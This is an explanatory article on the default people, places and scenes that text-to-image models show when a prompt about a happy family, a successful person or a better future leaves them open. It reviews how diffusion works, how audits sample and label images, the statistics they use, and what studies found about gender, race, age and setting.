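# Whose good future do image models depict by default?

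## What does an image model do when a prompt leaves out the people and the place?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), users make 4 billion images a week with that company's tools alone. Prompts are often short, so much of what appears in the picture is not specified by the user. Usually nobody minds, but it matters more when someone asks for a picture of something good, such as a happy home or a fairer society, because the picture also shows who lives there and how.

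The prompt "a happy family in a better future" establishes that there are several people, that they are happy, and that the year is later than now. The user has not chosen any of the other details a picture needs. It has to show a definite number of people, each with an apparent age and sex, a skin tone, hair and clothes. Their ages and the way they stand together suggest relationships, such as two parents with two children, a grandmother raising a grandson, or two women with a baby. They have to be somewhere, perhaps in a high-rise flat or a farmyard, and the buildings and plants suggest a country, or at least a climate. Something visible also has to make the future "better", such as a household robot, a clean river or a street without cars.

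A prompt that leaves out the people and the place is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open something the picture must show. In *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) argue that any description of reasonable length is underspecified. In one of their examples, a man counts money in a car, and the picture needs banknotes, a licence plate and a steering wheel on one side or the other, all of which depend on the country. In another, a woman has breakfast beside her pet, and cultures differ on what counts as a breakfast or a pet. The camera angle also carries meaning, since film-makers shoot from below to make a person look powerful.

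### From words to a picture

Developers train these models on images paired with text. *Situating the social issues of image generation models* (Katirai, Garcia and colleagues, 2023) describes how programs collect these pairs from millions of websites, usually taking the text from the short description that a web page attaches to an image. One public collection, LAION-5B, holds about 5.85 billion pairs. Training adjusts the model so that, given a text, it produces something close to the image paired with that text. The model therefore learns what usually appears in images whose captions include the word "family", including much that the captions never mention.

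Many models do this by diffusion, which amounts to learning how to remove noise. The software takes a training picture, in a compressed numerical form z₀, and mixes it with random noise ε:

z_t = α_t z₀ + σ_t ε

Here t marks how far the process has gone. As t grows, α_t shrinks and σ_t grows, until almost nothing of the picture remains. A neural network learns to estimate the noise from the noisy version z_t, the value of t and an encoded form of the prompt. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise a little at a time. The prompt influences every step, but it contains no information about what the user left out.

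Repeated runs differ because each one normally starts from different noise, set by a number called the seed. One seed may lead to a family on a balcony and the next to a family in a garden. Some newer systems, including the one that OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes, are autoregressive, meaning they build a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. Their pictures vary because of random draws along the way. In both designs, each run produces one sample from a large range of possible pictures, some far more probable than others.

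Image models appear to settle some unmentioned details earlier than others. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to read the internal state of an image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, at steps 6, 13 and 21 of a 28-step run, and to answer questions about the finished picture. They asked 3,000 questions about details that the prompts had not mentioned. Answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint improved little between steps 6 and 21, which suggests that those features settle early. Answers about clothing, hair and colour improved a great deal, and the number of objects became readable only late. The test measures what the language model can read, so a wrong answer at step 6 does not prove that the detail was still undecided. The general order agrees with *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What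 to Draw?* (2026), which found that coarse decisions come first on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny labelled photographs.

In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) looked for where in the network an image model settles details that the prompt leaves out. They call these outcomes "implicit decisions", though nothing in the program deliberates. The team generated images from prompts such as "a photo of a person", used a separate classifier to label the results as male or female, and then checked which layers of the network already showed that difference. It was clearer in the layers where parts of the emerging picture exchange information than in the layers through which the prompt enters, which makes sense because the prompt didn't specify male or female. When the researchers altered the values in a few of the layers where it was clearer, the mix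 of men and women moved much closer to their target, so these layers influence the outcome and don't just correlate with it.

### One scene at a time

An image model has to show one person or group, in one place, doing one thing, while a language model can list several ways of living out a value in one response. Asked about happy families in a better future, a chatbot could describe four households in four countries, or it could write only "a family". *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) starts from this contrast in studying how image models depict ideals such as success and freedom.

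An image can partly avoid specifying what the prompt leaves out. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest blurring the background, turning figures away from the viewer, or drawing stick figures, which have no skin tone. But a drawing of stick figures still shows a specific number of people, usually of different heights, so a stick family of two tall and two short figures still depicts a particular kind of family. They also describe returning a set of different images that together cover the possible readings of the prompt. They expect this to be more workable in general, but note that someone must still decide which possibilities to include.

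### Defaults and rewritten prompts

A default is what a model tends to show when the prompt leaves a feature open. One picture of a white family in a suburb is almost no evidence of such a tendency. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues made fifty pictures from fifty seeds for each prompt with each of their four models, which is enough to give some evidence.

Runs can also vary a lot in some respects and hardly at all in others. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the examples of a wedding cake that may come out tall, tiered and white every time, and a prompt for just "a child" that might produce a smiling, neatly dressed child outdoors. For *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), Dai, Liu and colleagues asked four models for a bride beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony, without mentioning race, and the paper shows a white couple from each. They deliberately kept scenes in which one of these models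 leaned towards a stereotype, so the example illustrates a default but can't be used to estimate how common such defaults are.

Having a default is not a fault in itself. Flowers must have some colour, and few people will object if they are usually pink.

A language model may also rewrite a short prompt into a longer one before the image model receives it, which is called prompt expansion. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* gives an example from DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model that Microsoft retired in March 2026. The prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" became more than eighty words, with a setting sun, the Space Needle, green parks, the water of Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. Users of Microsoft's service could read the new text but could not turn the rewriting off. The practice continued after DALL-E 3. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, describes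 how the main language model automatically revises the prompt and how developers can look up the revised version.

Sentences added to a prompt for a skyline mostly supply decorative detail, but for "a happy family in a better future" they could set the number of children, the country and the presence of solar panels before any drawing starts. Some recent image models also have a built-in language model that is given standing instructions, known as a system prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) reports that changing these instructions reduced the demographic skew in pictures from two such models, SANA1.5 and Qwen-Image. Defaults therefore depend on the whole system, and the same image model can have different defaults in two different products.

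### A person, a household, a society

Requests for ideals come in three kinds, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to the others.

A prompt like "a successful person" or "a free person" describes an ideal person. The details it leaves open are mostly about the person's body and situation, such as age, sex, dress, and whether success happens in an office, a workshop or a kitchen. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues studied prompts of this kind, using mainly the pattern "a [value] person".

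The prompt "a happy family" calls for an ideal household, including the relationships between its members. A model could show men and women of every skin tone and still draw two parents with two children each time. An audit, which systematically generates many images from set prompts and records what they show, would not detect this pattern if it counted only faces. The home matters too, because a detached house with a lawn implies a certain income and kind of town.

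A prompt for "a better society" or "a good future" is a request for an ideal society. People may be tiny or missing in such a picture, and the prompt leaves open features such as buildings, energy, transport, nature and who has access to what. Much of what people want from a better society, such as fair courts and affordable medicine, is harder to draw than glass towers covered in plants. A picture of a better society may therefore lean towards architecture for reasons that have little to do with anyone's politics. The family prompt at the start belongs to both the second and third kinds.

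### What is not a default

A historical error occurs when an image contradicts known facts about the people named in the prompt, as when Google's Gemini drew some historical figures with the wrong ethnicity in 2024. OpenAI tests for historical accuracy separately from variety. In its 2025 addendum, it treats variety across repeated runs as the better result for open prompts such as "a doctor" or "a happy person". For "The founding fathers", the men who established the United States, it expects no variety, and it reports that the images matched the expected attributes 97% of the time with the GPT-4o generator and 92% with DALL-E 3. If a user explicitly asks for founding fathers of another ethnicity, OpenAI wants the model to comply.

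Getting a stated detail wrong is a failure to follow the prompt, not a default. Dai and colleagues asked Qwen-Image for a mover helping with a relocation and got a man, which is a default. They then asked for a woman mover and still got a man in every image they sampled. The default probably helps to cause that failure.

Image models sometimes refuse a request and return no picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that can refuse a request before it reaches the image model, and a monitoring model that can block the input or the finished image. These checks are meant to stop violent, sexual or otherwise prohibited material, but missing images can also complicate the study of ordinary prompts. In Dai and colleagues' test, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, and most of those requests concerned race, religion and profession. When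 missing images are concentrated in certain topics, the remaining images may not represent what the model would otherwise have drawn, so an audit that ignores the missing ones could misjudge the default.

### No census of the good future

A model's pictures of doctors can be compared with workforce statistics, because many countries count their doctors. If 90% of the doctors a model depicts are men and the national figure is 50%, the gap is a fact, whatever one thinks should follow from it. People can still disagree about which country to use, or whether the pictures should mirror the workforce at all. OpenAI says that its figures don't point to one "correct" balance of characteristics, and that its choices may not match the population of any particular region.

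The people in a good future cannot be counted. Population forecasts describe the future that demographers expect, but the user asked for a better one. The case of "a happy family" is less clear, since happy families exist today and researchers could survey how they live. But the survey would only cover families who are happy under present conditions, such as current incomes and laws, and an ideal may depart from those conditions.

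One could check a model's images against what people say they picture. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues tried something close to this, using an earlier cross-cultural study in which participants listed typical situations where they considered a given value important. For success, those included athletic training, academic exams and career advancement. The researchers call the comparison an approximation, and it is a loose one, because a situation in which success matters to someone is not the same as an image of a successful person. A better survey would narrow that gap, but people's answers would still draw on pictures they have already seen. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025) argue in *Aspirational Affordances of AI* that cultural works, including images, shape how people understand the world and how they imagine it could or should be. If they are right, pictures of ideals help form the opinions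 that one might use to check those pictures.

A developer who cannot look up the right answer needs some other rule for what to show. One option is neutrality, where the model aims to favour no contested view of the good life. Another is pluralism, where it aims to represent several reasonable views. A third is user steering, where the user sets what appears through the prompt, settings, stored preferences or answers to questions.

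## How are a model's defaults measured?

Applying any of these rules requires knowing what the model shows now. To find out, an auditor chooses prompts, generates many images from each one, labels what appears in them and reduces the labels to a few numbers. Most auditors then compare those numbers with a reference distribution, a mix of people or scenes that serves as the standard. Choices at each step can change the result considerably.

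### Choosing the prompts

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) studied how four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image models that anyone can download, depict men and women at work. They put each of 20 occupations into five phrasings, such as "a photo of a surgeon", "a person working as a surgeon" and "a headshot of a surgeon". With each model, they generated 20 images per phrasing, or 100 per occupation, for a total of 8,000 across the four models.

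The number of images limits how precise an audit can be. If n images are independent and a share p of them show women, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.5, that is about 10 percentage points for 100 images and about 22 points for 20. Twenty images are enough to show that a model nearly always draws surgeons as men, but not to distinguish a model that draws them as women 45% of the time from one that does so 55% of the time.

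Auditors use several phrasings because wordings that look equivalent can produce very different people. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, prompted two commercial models with "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", generating 400 images per phrase with each model. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced 99.2% men for "a human being", 92% for "an individual" and 64% for "a person", but only 27.5% for "someone". An audit using only one of these phrases would have been misleading about how the model draws an unspecified person. The other model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, produced at least 86% women for every phrase.

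Gupta and Brown also measured sensitivity to wording by the standard deviation of the percentage of men across their five phrasings. It rose from 9.6 points in the oldest model to 13.3 in the newest, and they conclude that newer versions depend more on phrasing. This is much weaker evidence than Balestrio's because, with 20 independent images per phrasing, chance alone would give a standard deviation of nearly 10 points for an occupation that the model draws as male three-quarters of the time.

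Auditors sometimes add words to a prompt to make the people in the images easier to label. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, used prompts like "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer" to avoid crowds and cartoons. This works well for counting men and women, but it would be a bad idea for "a happy family", where much of what an auditor wants to know is who appears together.

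### Labelling by people

Lyu and colleagues had two people label 6,000 images from three models as male, female or impossible to tell. To check labels like these, researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which the two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The labellers reached 0.86 for gender. About 12% of the images had no usable label because they showed several people, nobody, or someone whose face was hidden or blurred.

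People agree less about race. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), a study of a large public collection of captioned web images, human labellers reached a kappa of 0.654 and disagreed a lot over who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), coders who watched clips from OpenAI's video model Sora 2 agreed completely on gender, but kappa was 0.53 for race and 0.20 for apparent social and economic status, and the researchers dropped both from their analysis. The low agreement on status is a problem for anyone studying pictures of the good life, because wealth is often a large part of what differs between them. The coders also agreed on age 89% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 because 88% of the figures looked between 20 and 30, which made chance agreement high.

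All of these labels describe appearance. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) calls it "inherently impossible" to assess someone's gender or racial identity from looks alone, and the researchers asked their annotators for perceived categories. A generated figure has no actual identity, so "79% male" means that 79% of the figures looked male to the person or program that labelled them. Non-binary people are usually left out of the count because the common labelling programs offer only two gender options.

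Some attributes are hard to see in a picture. Dai and colleagues tested this by naming the attribute in the prompt, once in line with a stereotype and once against it, and checking whether a judge model could recognise it in the image. For socioeconomic status, disability, sexual orientation and nationality, the judge recognised both versions in at most 12% of cases. So if an audit finds few stereotypes about disability, the model may be free of them or the judge may be unable to detect them.

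### Labelling by machine

Most large audits use a program to label images, since labelling a set of 45,000 portraits by hand would take too long. Lyu and colleagues compared the labels from seven such programs with their own hand labels. They also gave each image model a bias score. For each prompt, they divided the difference between the numbers of men and women by their total, then averaged the results over all prompts. A score of 0 means an even split for every prompt, and 1 means that every prompt gives only men or only women.

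The image model Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 scored 0.631, the lowest of three models, when its images were labelled by hand. Labelling with a program called CLIP-Prob gave it 0.801, which is 27% too high and moved it to second place. CLIP-Prob was right about gender 98% of the time when it gave an answer, but it discarded any image on which its confidence was below 90%. That removed about four-fifths of the clear images, and those that remained were not a fair sample. Audits often quote a labelling program's high accuracy as reassurance, but high accuracy does not rule out this kind of error.

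Gupta and Brown made the opposite mistake and labeled every image. They used DeepFace, a face analysis program, with a setting that returns "man" or "woman" even when it finds no clear face. One of them checked 50 images by eye and agreed with 48 of the labels. Lyu and colleagues found many unusable images, so some of Gupta and Brown's 8,000 labels probably belong to pictures in which a person couldn't tell whether the subject was a man or a woman. Overall, 76.4% of the labels were male, and an even split would produce that figure only if a great many errors went in the same direction.

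Two judge models can also disagree about how often a stereotype appears. Dai and colleagues had two judges label the same images from Qwen-Image, an open Chinese model. One found the stereotype in 52.5% of the images whose prompts left the attribute open, and the other in 37.0%. They gave opposite answers for only 0.8% of images, and most of the gap arose because the second judge answered "neither" far more often. The direction of the default is therefore well supported, but its measured size depends on how readily the judge answers "neither".

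Labelling whole scenes takes more work than labelling faces because scenes have no ready list of categories. In their audit of prompts about human values, De Rosa Palmini and colleagues used a model that can read images to answer five questions about each picture's people, their appearance, the objects, the setting and the action. A program then grouped similar answers, and a language model named the groups. Each group is a visual prototype, a recurring combination of person, clothing, action and setting, such as a suited man at an office desk. When the researchers checked 100 descriptions by hand, 83 captured the fine detail and 17 were vaguer but still correct.

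### From labels to numbers

Suppose 50 pictures of "a happy family" include 35 in a suburban garden, 5 on a beach, 5 in a kitchen and 5 in a city park. The simplest measure is the class share, which is the number of images in a category divided by the total:

p_i = n_i / N

The shares here are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

Shannon entropy reduces the whole set of shares to one number that is low when one category dominates and high when the categories are even:

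H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

For the family pictures, H is 1.36 bits. The maximum for K categories is log₂ K, which is 2 bits for four scenes. Dividing H by this maximum gives 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The effective number, also known as the inverse Simpson index, is a more intuitive measure. It is the number of equally common scenes that would be as varied as this set.

N_eff = 1 / Σ p_i²

The squares add up to 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, so N_eff is 1/0.52, or 1.92. The model drew four scenes, but the set is about as varied as one split evenly between two scenes. The 0.52 is also the chance that two pictures picked at random (with the first put back) show the same scene. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues use N_eff to measure breadth, the effective number of different scenes a model gives for one prompt.

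Both measures depend on how finely the auditor sorts the pictures. If the garden, the beach and the park all count as "outdoors", the same pictures split 45 to 5 and the effective number falls to 1.22. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues deal with this by computing breadth twice, once for detailed prototypes and once for broader situations such as "office work". Neither entropy nor breadth shows which scene dominates. Replacing the gardens with thirty-five farmyards would leave both values unchanged, so the auditor still has to publish each scene's share.

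### OpenAI's 2025 evaluation

OpenAI's 2025 addendum contains the most detailed demographic figures the company has released for an image generator. OpenAI tested open prompts for individuals, such as "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers, running each prompt twenty times. It measured the share of each demographic class and the entropy on a 0 to 1 scale, and counted the prompts that produced more than one value of an attribute across their twenty runs.

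| Measure | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals: men / women | 86% / 14% | 79% / 21% |
| Individuals: gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Individuals: prompts with more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Individuals: white | 90% | 67% |
| Individuals: race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Individuals: prompts with more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Groups: gender entropy | 0.82 | 0.95 |
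| Groups: white | 81% | 64% |
| Groups: race entropy | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The 79/21 gender split for individuals has an entropy of about 0.74, but OpenAI reports 0.27, probably because it calculated entropy for each prompt separately and then averaged the results. If 79 out of a hundred prompts always gave men and the other 21 always gave women, the pooled pictures would have an entropy of 0.74, but each prompt would have an entropy of zero.

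The addendum's wording suggests that the entropy is an average over prompts, but OpenAI never says so outright. It writes that it computes class probabilities for images "generated against the same prompt", and that it added the other two measures because those probabilities are hard to interpret across many prompts. The figures are also consistent with an average. If 54% of prompts gave only men or only women, those prompts contribute zero, and the other 46% must average about 0.59 to bring the overall figure to 0.27. A prompt has roughly that entropy when three pictures in twenty show the less common gender, so the other 46% mostly leaned heavily toward one gender.

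The race figures show the same gap. The pooled shares for the newer system would give about 0.53, while OpenAI reports 0.36. For gender in groups, the gap almost disappears, as expected when each picture contains several people. The figure for each prompt is also closer to what a user experiences, because someone who asks for a doctor and gets twenty men is not helped by the women who appear when other people ask for nurses.

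Counting the prompts that produce more than one value for an attribute, such as race, is a lenient test because a single exception is enough. A model that draws a woman 5% of the time will include at least one in 64% of twenty-image sets. The 85% result for race is therefore compatible with a strong default towards white people. Representation also changed unevenly between the two systems. Black people rose from 0% to 19% of individuals, while East Asian people fell from 7% to 2% and Southeast Asian people stayed at 0%. Neither system produced anyone in the darkest of four skin-tone bands.

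A developer could raise all these numbers by adding variety to every picture, including pictures of people whose appearance is documented. OpenAI's separate test for historical accuracy checks for this, and the newer system's higher score on it suggests that the extra variety did not lead to more historical errors. OpenAI gives only examples of its prompts, so nobody outside the company can repeat either test.

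### What developers have published since

OpenAI's more recent system cards contain no evaluation of this kind. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and the September card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 give detailed results on how well the company blocks sexual, violent, hateful and otherwise prohibited pictures, but no figures for the gender, race, skin tone or age of the people in ordinary ones. OpenAI may still run the tests internally, but the public cannot tell from the cards whether the defaults have changed since March 2025.

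*Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on an earlier model, gives similar figures. The share of prompts with uniform results for perceived gender fell from 50% with Imagen 2 to 15.5% with Imagen 3, and for skin tone from 26% to 20%. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's because the two companies used different prompts and categories. For the more recent Nano Banana 2, Google DeepMind lists representation as a subject of its evaluations, which gives outsiders much less to check than a table of results.

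### Comparing with a population

Gupta and Brown compared their images with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Women make up 48% of American scientists in those figures, but between 1% and 18% of the scientists that the four models drew. Even with official statistics, the reference figure depends on which jobs a word covers. "Scientist" covers physicists, about 20% of whom are women, and psychologists, about 75%. "Cleaner" could mean janitors (29% women) or housekeepers (89%), so the researchers used a weighted average of 46%. The models drew 8% to 20% of cleaners as women, which is below all three figures, but the gap is much larger if "cleaner" means housekeepers than if it means janitors.

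Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, reviewed research from 2022 to 2025 and found that studies commonly compared models' images with one of two references, equal shares for every group or real-world statistics. Researchers seldom defended their choice of reference, which depends on values and can't be settled by measurement. They also seldom stated how large a gap from the reference would be acceptable. Without such a limit, any reduction in the gap can be called a success, and a reader can't tell a real failure from noise in the sampling or the labels.

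The most elaborate comparison with population data so far is *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026). Its method comes from American anti-discrimination law, where courts accept indirect evidence such as how a lender treats certain neighbourhoods or how an employer treats certain names. The team prompted three models for a person from a given place, with a given job or with a given surname. None of the prompts mentioned race, but the US census gives a racial breakdown for each place, job and surname. The team used 50 of each and generated 100 images per prompt from each model. To make labelling easier, they asked for the style of an ID photo, with the person facing the camera with a neutral expression. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to assign each face to a racial category.

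They measured the gap with total variation distance:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P is the model's distribution, Q is the census distribution, and the sum runs over the racial categories. The distance is the share of images that would have to change category for the two distributions to match. Flux Schnell, from the German company Black Forest Labs, averaged 0.310, Google's Imagen 4 Fast averaged 0.312, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo averaged 0.452. With 100 images, chance alone would give a distance of a few hundredths, so it can't explain distances this large.

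All three models drew a smaller share of Black people than the census reports. Imagen 4 Fast fell short for every prompt where the census share was above 5%, and its shortfall was largest for places and surnames with many Black people. For "a person from Baltimore", it drew far too many white people compared with the census. For surnames strongly linked to one national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, every model came close to the census.

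The distance is a poor guide to which model is "better", since even the two nearly tied scores come from different errors. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census largely because it drew a much higher share of Asian people than the United States has, which would be less unusual compared with the world's population. It also produced the widest range of skin tones and the darkest on average. Mucher and colleagues do not recommend census accuracy as a goal. They note that about 5% of American lawyers are Black, and leave it to schools and other buyers to decide whether pictures of lawyers should reflect that.

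The labels are least reliable for Hispanic people. Two members of the team agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.786 overall, and with Gemini at 0.715 on average, but agreement on the Hispanic category was only 0.463. Gemini often labelled people as Hispanic when the human reviewers saw them as white. The method also needs a population to compare the images with, so it can be used for images of surgeons or people called Nguyen, but not for images of "a free person" or "a better society".

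### Combinations that averages conceal

Fifty pictures could show 25 men, all light-skinned, and 25 women, all dark-skinned. Separate counts of gender and skin tone would both look balanced, and only a count of the combinations would reveal the pattern. Smith and colleagues found that automated audits that count combinations usually cover only gender and race.

Pooling results from different models is just as risky. Across the two models Balestrio tested, 61.5% of the people looked like women, but Gemini produced 93.7% women and GPT Image produced 70.6% men. A newer model may also improve on one attribute but not another. Gupta and Brown found that the share of men fell from 81% in Stable Diffusion XL to 70% in the newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, while the share of white people rose slightly, from 60.7% to 62.0%.

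One attribute can also distort the measurement of another. Balestrio found that prompts that produced more women also produced darker measured skin, but also noticed that the models often put blush on women's cheeks, which shifts the colour readings. Make-up may therefore explain some of the apparent link between gender and skin tone.

Counting people by group also doesn't show how varied each group is. Mucher and colleagues measured this by using a program to turn each face into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. In all three models, faces labelled Black were the most alike of any group, relative to their similarity to faces outside the group. In Imagen 4 Fast, average similarity was 0.405 among the darkest-skinned faces and 0.183 in the next band of skin tones, but the model had produced only 40 faces in the darkest band.

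## Who appears when the prompt asks for a happy, successful or free person?

De Rosa Palmini and colleagues ran a single audit of who appears in pictures of ideal people, what those people do and where they do it. They took most of their ideals from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Researchers have found the theory's structure in more than 80 countries. It lists 56 values and sorts them into ten types by the motive behind them. Achievement includes being successful, capable and ambitious. Benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people one often meets, includes being helpful, honest and forgiving. Among the other types are power, security, tradition and hedonism, Schwartz's term for pleasure and enjoyment.

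Most of the list came from psychology, so the auditors had less room to pick words they expected to produce striking pictures. They added some related words, such as "generous" and "empathetic", which brought the total to 70 values. For each value they wrote a positive prompt, such as "a successful person", and a negative one, such as "an unsuccessful person". They ran each of the 140 prompts fifty times on each of four models (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image), producing 28,000 images.

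The prompts don't always match the ideals they stand for. No prompt uses the word "happy", and the closest to "a free person" is "a free-spirited person", which describes temperament more than liberty. Some negative prompts name a fault ("a selfish person"), but others describe someone most people would find acceptable, such as "a cautious person" (the negative of "a daring person") or "a secular person" (the negative of "a devout person").

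To find recurring scenes, the researchers converted the written description of each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions had similar numbers. They then grouped the descriptions using k-means, an algorithm that assigns each description to the nearest of a set number of centre points, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. They pooled the descriptions from all models and prompts before grouping them, so an office scene from Gemini could be grouped with one from FLUX.2, and a picture of ambition with one of success. This produced 121 visual prototypes, which the researchers sorted into 56 broader situations such as "office work".

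This grouping probably misses rare scenes. With 28,000 pictures and 121 prototypes, the average group holds about 230 pictures, so a scene that appears only ten or twenty times is likely to end up inside a larger group.

### Success at a desk, pleasure on a beach

Across the positive prompts, the average breadth was 4.69 prototypes, or 3.50 situations, where fifty completely different pictures would score 50. The situation count is lower because some of the variety is superficial. For example, a man at an office desk and a woman at an office desk are two prototypes but one situation. The same team showed in a separate steering experiment that the models can draw other scenes when a prompt describes them, so the narrowness is a default rather than a limit on what they can depict.

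Achievement was the narrowest of the ten types. On average, a suited man at an office desk accounts for 62.8% of the pictures of "a successful person", but the models differed widely. FLUX.2 had a breadth of exactly 1.00, so all fifty of its pictures belonged to one prototype. Qwen-Image had a breadth of 1.37, Gemini 4.55 and Stable Diffusion 6.72. For the average to be 62.8%, FLUX.2 must have drawn the man at the desk every time and Qwen-Image about 85% of the time. That leaves an average of about a third for Gemini and Stable Diffusion, and Stable Diffusion usually drew something else.

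The man at the desk was also the most common picture of a "capable", "intelligent", "obedient", "law-abiding" or even "healthy" person, so he may represent a respectable adult in general as much as success. Other values had their own stock scenes. "A daring person" was usually a man hiking up a mountain with a backpack, and "a wise person" was usually an old man reading in a library. The most common picture of "a just person" was a man in armour fighting with a sword in a city.

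For pleasure, the pictures moved from offices to beaches and from men to women. When the prompt was "a pleasure-seeking person", women in swimwear on a beach made up 27.7% of the images, women lounging in silk robes with wine 15.8%, and women drinking cocktails by the beach 14.3%. The prompt's suggestion of indulgence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the milder "a person who enjoys life" also most often produced a woman in a bikini on a beach. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues point out that the pictures leave out dancing, sport and public festivals, which are common and often cheap ways to enjoy oneself.

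The team also sorted every prototype by setting, number of people, activity and the social position that the clothes and objects suggest. Only 1.7% of the positive pictures fell into the category for service and manual occupations, whose typical signs are aprons, hard hats, lab coats and medical scrubs. More than half of these show painters at easels, drawn for "a creative person", or armed men in uniform, drawn for "a patriotic person". Nurses, cooks and builders hardly appear, even for values such as helpfulness and competence.

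The researchers counted office workers under formal dress, so the people outside the 1.7% are not necessarily idle. The figure is also approximate, because they assigned a category to each prototype rather than each picture. A few nurses in a group of mostly other people would not count as nurses. Still, if nurses or cooks had been common in the pictures of helpful or capable people, they would have formed their own group.

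### Who stands for good and bad qualities

Men appeared in 60.6% of the positive pictures and women in 30.6%. Most of the rest presumably showed mixed groups or nobody. The male share was highest for qualities linked to competence, at 86.7% for "creative", 82.3% for "ambitious" and 81.2% for "successful". Women appeared more often in pictures of freedom, pleasure and enjoying life.

Men made up an even larger share of the negative pictures, at 84.8%, so the models don't associate men only with good qualities. They depict men as both successful and unsuccessful, while women appear mainly in pictures of leisure, freedom and care. The pictures of failure are also more extreme than the prompts require. Signs of hardship, such as torn clothes and ruined buildings, appeared in 47.5% of the pictures of "a poor person", which roughly fits the prompt. But they also appeared in 38.0% of the pictures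 of "a neglectful person" and 20.7% of those of "an unsuccessful person", a description that could equally apply to someone who has failed an exam or lost a business.

Adults made up 91.4% of the positive pictures and older people 5.2%. Most of the older people appeared for a few qualities, making up 86.7% of the pictures for wisdom, 42.2% for humility and 28.6% for respect for tradition. Children almost never appeared without adults, partly because "a person" usually suggests an adult in English. But that can't explain why the models depict people over sixty as wise so much more often than as successful or adventurous.

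The program that described the pictures recorded apparent sex and age but not race or skin tone, so this audit can't show whether the man at the desk is usually white.

### Does "a person" simply mean one person?

A single figure appeared in 89.0% of the positive pictures. Even for benevolence, which is about other people, the share was 62.8%. Among the negative prompts, every picture of "an uncaring person" showed someone alone.

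The prompts asked for "a person", which could explain why most pictures show a single figure. To test this, the researchers ran the positive values again with two other wordings, "a group of successful people" and "an image representing success". With the second, which doesn't mention people, the share of pictures with a single figure fell from about 90% to 78.4%, while the share with a group rose only from 6.7% to 7.7%. Pictures without people also became more common.

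The objection is partly right, since the wording accounts for about twelve percentage points. But most pictures still showed one person when the prompt didn't ask for any. The 78.4% is better evidence of a default than the 89.0% that the researchers put first, because its prompts left the number of people open. Changing the wording affected the places, activities and clothes much less, so the offices and suits don't depend on the word "person".

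### How people describe the same values

Showing solitary figures nearly eighty per cent of the time might not be narrow if people also think of success and kindness that way. For comparison, the researchers used the cross-cultural study mentioned earlier, which asked 227 people in the UK and 214 in India for typical situations involving 21 of the same values. They grouped the answers into situations and repeatedly drew random samples of fifty to match the fifty images per prompt. The average breadth was 15.20 situations for people and 3.46 for the models.

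For success, people's answers included athletic training (11.9%), exams (8.0%) and career advancement (5.3%), and no single situation came close to a majority. Offices were the setting for 70.2% of the models' pictures. For daring, 75.0% of the models' pictures showed mountain hiking, which made up 9.0% of people's answers. People and models were closest on "a varied life", where people scored 10.59 and the models 6.23. Over all 21 values, the models covered 45 kinds of situation, not many fewer than the 52 people covered, but their pictures for any one value repeated the same few scenes.

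Besides the mismatch between a situation where success matters and a picture of a successful person, several features of the comparison favour people. Each participant gave between two and seven situations per value, and someone who has just mentioned exams will probably mention something else next. An image model starts again with every run, so its earlier pictures don't steer it away from repetition. The human sample also combines hundreds of people in two countries, while the figure of 3.46 averages four models measured separately. The researchers also grouped the human answers separately from the pictures, using only the people and actions mentioned, and breadth depends heavily on how the answers and pictures are grouped.

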